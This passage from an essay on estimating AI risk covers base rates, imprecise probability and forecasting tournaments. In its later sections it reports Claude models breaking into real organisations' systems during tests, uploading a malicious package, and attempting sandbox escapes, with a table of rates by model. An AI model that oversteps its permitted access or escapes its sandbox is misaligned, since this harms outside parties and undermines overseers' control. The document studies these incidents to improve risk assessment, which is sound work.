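Small errors also compound. If experts overestimated each of nine steps by 10%, the product would be about 2.4 times the true value. Splitting a step further makes each part easier to think about, but adds another factor to multiply and another chance to leave out a route the attackers might take.

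### What is missing from the list

A Bayesian network usually includes a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens for some reason the diagram doesn't show. It plays much the same role as Kaplan and Garrick's category "other". In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they haven't included every path. An attack by any path they left out therefore adds nothing to the estimated risk.

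The selection of scenarios has a similar effect. One set of categories for attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations, too many to model. The researchers preferred those that were common in the past, and they accept that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI-written worms. They argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That may be fair for total ordinary losses, but the argument is weaker for catastrophes, because one omitted scenario could cause more harm than all the included ones combined.

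Some risks don't fit into a chain. The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so an analyst can't directly draw a fall in prices that causes sales that cause a further fall. The analyst has to unroll the loop into a separate copy of the network for each moment, and someone has to estimate how strongly each copy affects the next. Murray and colleagues designed their method for harms with an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable loss, and they don't claim it works for diffuse risks that cascade over time. Herding in the smart grid is much closer to a diffuse risk of this kind. So the scenarios that are most useful for finding problems between agents tend to describe the risks that the quantitative method handles worst.

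People also misjudge how likely scenarios are, because vivid detail makes a story seem more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, even though a break and an invasion together can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the story easier to believe.

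People also underestimate the possibilities that a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems". People attributed about 8% of failures to that last category. When the researchers removed several branches for a second group, the figure should have risen to about 47%, because "all other problems" now included the missing causes. It rose only to about 14%. A polished list of nine attacks could easily have the same effect on a reader, even if it comes with a warning that it is incomplete.

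Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain protects against the forecasters' mistake, because the product can't exceed the probability of any single step, but it doesn't account for branches the chain leaves out.

### Choosing with a range

Suppose the purchasing company could hold every large order for an hour so that a person can review it. The hold would cost $50,000 a year and would reliably prevent a ruinous order, which would cost $10 million. The feed goes wrong about once every three years. On average, the hold pays for itself if more than about 1.4% of feed errors get past all three safeguards.

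The hold isn't worth its cost if the safeguards are independent, or only as correlated as diverse electronics usually are. It is just about worth its cost if a tenth of errors are subtle, as in the Bayesian network, and well worth it if the safeguards are as correlated as the panel of AI judges might be. If the company knows only the three separate failure rates, its expected loss without the hold could be anywhere from $0 to $365,000 a year.

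The company can keep that range instead of picking a number inside it by using the theory of imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley set out at length in 1991. The event's lower probability is the most, in dollars, that you would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and its upper probability is the least you would accept to sell such a ticket. Murray and colleagues considered this approach for their methodology, but noted that the calculations can be demanding.

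Decision-makers with a range of estimates still need a rule for choosing. One cautious rule is to pick the option whose worst expected result is best, which here means buying the hold, since $50,000 is less than $365,000. But this rule depends entirely on the worst end of the range, which is usually the part analysts know least about, so someone who can stretch the range far enough can justify almost any precaution.

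Even a wide range rules out some choices. A control costing $400,000 a year isn't worth its cost even at the top of the range, $365,000, unless the company will pay extra to avoid a large loss. Critics of imprecise probability often object that a wide range permits any choice, and they are partly right, because a manager who wants the hold will quote $365,000 and one who doesn't will quote zero. To compare the actual rate with the 1.4% threshold, the company could plant 1,000 realistic errors and count how many get past all three safeguards. That would easily distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 22. It would not reliably distinguish 1.4% from 1.7%, but at those rates the two options cost about the same, so a wrong choice does little harm.

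The philosopher Adam Elga raised a sharper objection in 2010. Suppose you think the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both earns $5 whether or not it rains. But each bet alone has an expected loss at one end of your range, so a rule that permits refusing any such bet would let you refuse both and give up a certain $5. One reply is that you should judge the two bets together as a plan. Similarly, the company should compare whole packages of safeguards instead of approving or rejecting each one separately.

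Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts with a proposed plan instead of probabilities. Analysts test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures that cover the full range of each uncertain quantity. They then look for the conditions that the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. When they tried this with a water agency in southern California, the existing plan failed mainly in futures that combined a drier climate, less imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could see what to watch for and which measures it could add later without agreeing on a probability for each of these conditions.

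The purchasing company might then plan to start without the hold, test the safeguards together every month, and introduce the hold if joint misses pass 1%. This is often the most sensible way to handle a range, provided there is time to react. Waiting for evidence is much less attractive when the first failure could be irreversible.

Scenario analysis also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide which futures to include and what counts as failure. If a plan fails in 60% of the simulated futures, we can't conclude that it has a 60% chance of failing, because the futures may not be equally likely. And if the simulation leaves out how the agents react to one another, simulating a thousand futures won't show the effects of those reactions.

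### A low estimate with a short life

The reasons an estimate is low can matter as much as the figure itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claimed in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

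METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less on their training or the safeguards around them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

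An event tree shows why the reason for a low estimate matters. For this kind of catastrophe, a model has to have a harmful aim, be able to carry it out, and get past the safeguards. Suppose the probabilities of these steps are 10%, 1% and 50%, which multiply to 1 in 2,000. Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 1% give the same product, but the first estimate is low mainly because the model is weak, and the second mainly because the safeguards are strong. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the aim, the first risk becomes fifty times as large and the second stays the same. An estimate that is low for METR's reason, that the model is weak, therefore has to be redone for each more capable model.

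METR's agreement is also fairly weak evidence, because METR wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR would probably have reached the same verdict either way, its agreement adds little support to the original claim.

### What the EU asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits developers of the most advanced models who sign it to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model how the harm could come about using methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate its probability and severity. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

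Under the code, a developer may express a risk estimate as a probability distribution, a range, a position on a grid of likelihood against impact, or a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable while numerical estimates are as uncertain as those for ransomware, but it makes different companies' estimates hard to compare. Developers also decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. The rules are much stricter in aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

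The code does list collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that developers should consider. But each developer assesses its own models. Even if five developers each modelled their own agents carefully, the code wouldn't require any of them to model how a thousand of those agents would react together to the same false price.

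## When do past cases offer a usable base rate for AI risk?

The event tree for the purchasing agents started from a figure for how often the price feed goes wrong, and neither a tree nor a simulation can supply that figure. People usually estimate it from a set of past cases, called a reference class. The frequency of the event in that class is the base rate, a starting estimate for the next case. Planners of roads and railways have used base rates with some success, but most AI risks lack the conditions that made this possible.

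### Eight years for a school curriculum

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member estimated how long the work would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same point. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

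Flyvbjerg (2006) retells this story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* to introduce reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution, without having to imagine what might go wrong.

On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Errors caused by poor data should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink with experience, so Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement by promoters competing for money.

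The UK's Department for Transport used such records to set standard additions to project budgets. A road needs 15% more than its planners' estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 32% more for an 80% chance. For rail, the additions are 40% and 57%. Consultants first applied them in 2004 to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for surprises. Replacing that allowance with the 57% addition raised the total to £400 million.

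The city later built a line covering much of that route. It opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, though the city had budgeted £545 million for a longer line. One tram line is weak evidence for the method, but in 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with two standard methods on records of real projects, and it gave the best forecasts of both cost and duration.

The method suits construction because planners can compare costs with budgets across hundreds of finished projects. The errors in their cost estimates have also stayed about the same size for decades. Flyvbjerg deplores that lack of progress, but it makes the errors on past roads a good guide to the likely error on a new one.

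Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that choosing a reference class is harder for an unfamiliar technology. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), which applies the method to dams, cites a similar objection about rare megaprojects unlike anything built before. A population of AI agents is more like those megaprojects than like a road.

### One case, many classes

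Even a life insurer has to decide which class to put a customer in. A 50-year-old smoker can also be a marathon runner, and the two groups die at different rates. A case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data don't determine which one to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this reference class problem affects every major account of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

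The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had earlier proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But smokers and marathon runners overlap without either group containing the other, so neither is the narrower class for a customer who belongs to both. Narrower classes also have fewer cases, and the narrowest possible class contains only the customer, who is still alive, so it has no deaths from which to estimate a rate.

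Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice can matter. The rule starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the record. If s of the past n years contained a failure, the chance of one next year is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose the purchasing company trades in a market run mostly by AI agents, and that market has gone three years without a system-wide failure. The rule gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance of a failure next year. An analyst might instead use 40 years of computer-driven trading and count two failures, the crash of October 1987 and the flash crash of May 2010. That gives 3/42, or 7%. Another analyst might add the sudden swing in US Treasury bonds in October 2014 and the pound's plunge in October 2016. Four failures give 5/42, or 12%.

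The 7% estimate deserves more trust than the 20% because it mostly reflects the record, while the 20% mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption. With no evidence, the rule gives 50%, and three years without an event lower that only to 20%. Another common starting assumption gives the formula (s + ½)/(n + 1), which lowers the 20% to 12.5% but the 7% only to 6%.

The analyst could also start with the 40 years and add the three clean years, which gives 3/45, or just under 7%. This is sensible if agent markets fail about as often as older ones. If someone suspects that they fail five times as often, the three clean years are only weak evidence against that, because they are only about three times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. The analyst then has to argue from causes, such as whether the agents share a model and how fast they can trade. If that doesn't settle the rate,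 the company can keep the whole range, as in imprecise probability.

### An average without its worst cases

A good base rate for how often something fails may still be a poor guide to how much damage the failures do. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 finished IT projects that cost $56.5 billion in total. Most overruns were fairly small, but extreme ones were much more common than a normal distribution would predict. The overruns followed a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution of the kind Taleb stressed for epidemics.

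If losses follow a power law, the chance that one exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss the law covers. A lower α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the worst fraction p of losses accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the average loss. The worst 0.1% of losses account for 1% of the average loss if α is 3, and 53% if α is 1.1.

If AI failures cost at least $10,000 each and α is 1.1, the true average cost is $110,000. In a record of 100 past failures, there is a 90% chance that none is among the costliest 0.1% of failures, and without those the expected average is only about $51,000. If α is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the recorded average tends to keep rising as cases accumulate.

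A future loss could exceed the largest one so far. If conditions stay the same and cases are independent, then after n losses the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the largest yet. If losses also follow a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that a new record is at least ten times the previous one is 10^(−α), which is 8% if α is 1.1 and 0.1% if α is 3.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the heavy tail arises because parts depend on one another, so a fault in one causes faults in others. They showed in a simulation that this could produce such a tail, though other mechanisms might too. Interacting agents depend on one another in much the same way, so their losses may well also be heavy-tailed.

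### Counting break-ins without counting runs

Public databases of AI incidents collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in one such database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 100 million to 300 million between late 2023 and late 2024. If all AI use grew that fast, reported incidents per user fell by almost half. Journalists' interest may also have changed, so we can't tell from the count whether AI became safer. Road-safety agencies account for growth in driving by dividing deaths by miles driven, but nobody publishes an equivalent figure for AI.

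News reports also leave out incidents that the victims don't notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search.

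In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers install software from, and 15 outside systems installed the package.

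The disclosures show that this can happen, so it belongs on Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios as a known event. It happened in at least seven test runs, but the disclosures don't give a rate. Six runs were known in July, out of the 141,006 that Anthropic had reviewed, or 1 in 23,500. By September the company had searched about 481 million transcripts, and seven runs out of that total is 1 in 69 million.

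The second figure is about 3,000 times lower because the wider search included training episodes and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The relevant total is the number of runs with both a hacking task and an open connection, and neither search total is that number. The break-in rate would be 1% if there were 700 such runs, but 0.01% if there were 70,000. Run length also matters, since these runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and a short test offers less opportunity for trouble.

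Even with the right total, the range for the rate would be wide because the seven runs weren't independent. Four of them attacked the same company in the same test, and one outside partner built all the tests involved. The top of the 95% interval for the rate is about nine times the bottom if we treat the four incidents as independent, and about 220 times if we treat them as one mistake with several results.

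The count also depends on how the class is defined, and could be four, five or six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. This counts as a case of unauthorized actions during tests, but not as a configuration mistake. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test through a previously unknown software flaw.

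Anthropic changed how it classified the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. Researchers showed each piece of output from Mythos 5's run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time.

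### Does an old model's record carry over?

In July, Anthropic noticed that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop after identifying its target as real. It took this as tentative evidence that newer models behave better, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. That caution was justified, because the model's stopping may have been luck. When researchers later reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

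Anthropic then built simulated versions of the tests and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model did something severely harmful in a hacking task with no permitted solution, and how often it tried to escape its sandbox (a sealed test environment) during other computing work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
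| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first four models averaged 27% on the hacking task. Using that average to predict Mythos 5's rate would have given an estimate too low by a factor of three, and using Mythos 5's rate to predict Mythos 5.1's would have given one too high by a factor of 2.5. A fixed discount for old data would not have helped, because the errors go in opposite directions. How well past results predict new ones also varies by task. Attempted escapes disappeared between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but a third of Mythos 5.1's hacking runs still ended in serious harm.

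Part of the reason is probably that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, a decision it now considers a mistake. A customer who knew only the model's name and test scores could not have accounted for the missing exercises.

These percentages aren't base rates for ordinary use either, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often real users create similar conditions, and as with the faulty price feed, estimating the risk requires that frequency.

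Records of routine errors are easier to carry over to a new model, because a company can check whether they still apply. Before switching models, the purchasing company can give the new one 1,000 of last year's orders and compare the mistakes. If the rates and kinds of error match, last year's log is still useful. This test is too small to check failures that occur once in 100,000 orders, for which the old record would be most valuable.

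### Asking forecasters to weigh the classes

People with good forecasting records are an obvious choice to decide how much weight each reference class deserves. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were specialists in various risks, and the rest were superforecasters, whose good records came mostly from short-range questions about politics and economics.

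The choice of reference class for advanced AI is unusually open. AI could be one more technology that alarmed people, and most such technologies did less harm than people feared. It could also be like the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for other species. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 that Hadshar reports in a summary written with the institute.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
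|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Different views about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour at low cost arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

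In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that participants had four months and cash incentives to persuade one another, yet neither group changed the other's views much. They suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already thought because no result would soon prove them wrong.

Some shorter-range questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Across four AI benchmarks and contests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3%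 and 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and much more carbon capture than there turned out to be.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd wrote in October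 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before.

Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, so this review is less systematic than the institute's scoring, but both show errors in the same direction. Forecasters did better on the economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

### Forecasts that stay unscored

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on existential risk, so forecasters' record on AI progress so far doesn't show whether those more worried about catastrophe or those less worried are more reliable about it.

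Waiting won't quickly settle whether the superforecasters or the experts made the better forecast. If 2100 arrives without an AI catastrophe, that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because their median forecast gave it a probability of 97.9% and the experts' gave it 88%. Fifty independent questions with the same forecasts and no catastrophes would favour the superforecasters by about 200 to 1, but there is only one century to observe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

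As a substitute, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of the risk. That might be a sign of good judgement, but Hadshar points out that the superforecasters outperformed others by predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

We also can't tell from known biases whether the estimates are too high or too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) cites research finding that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, which would make the forecasts of catastrophe too high. But underestimating AI progress could make them too low.

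An AI system can now produce a thousand forecasts of catastrophe in an afternoon, but more forecasts won't make up for the lack of outcomes to score them against. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question.

### Is a rough number better than none?

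Defenders of rough base rates can point to the tournament's results. Individual participants failed to beat two rules that amount to crude base rates, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, but much of risk assessment also concerns unlikely events. People who ignore past cases still make estimates, as Kahneman's colleagues did when they guessed 18 to 30 months, and those estimates are often worse.

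Critics reply that a rough number anchors people, meaning that they stay too close to it even when they know it is poor. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

Estimates of extinction seem to be at least as easy to shift. In a public survey discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds format may not be the only cause, because examples of very rare events could also have lowered the answers. An employee of the institute thought tournament participants were probably less susceptible,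 but nobody had tested this.

The defenders have the better case when the base rate comes from many comparable cases, as with roads, because anchoring on it then mostly improves estimates. The critics are right about figures such as the 20% from three years without a failure, which looks like evidence but is mostly an assumption. The purchasing company can reduce the harm from anchoring on such a figure by asking its managers for their own estimates first, then showing them the 20% and the 7% together, with the number of years and failures behind each.
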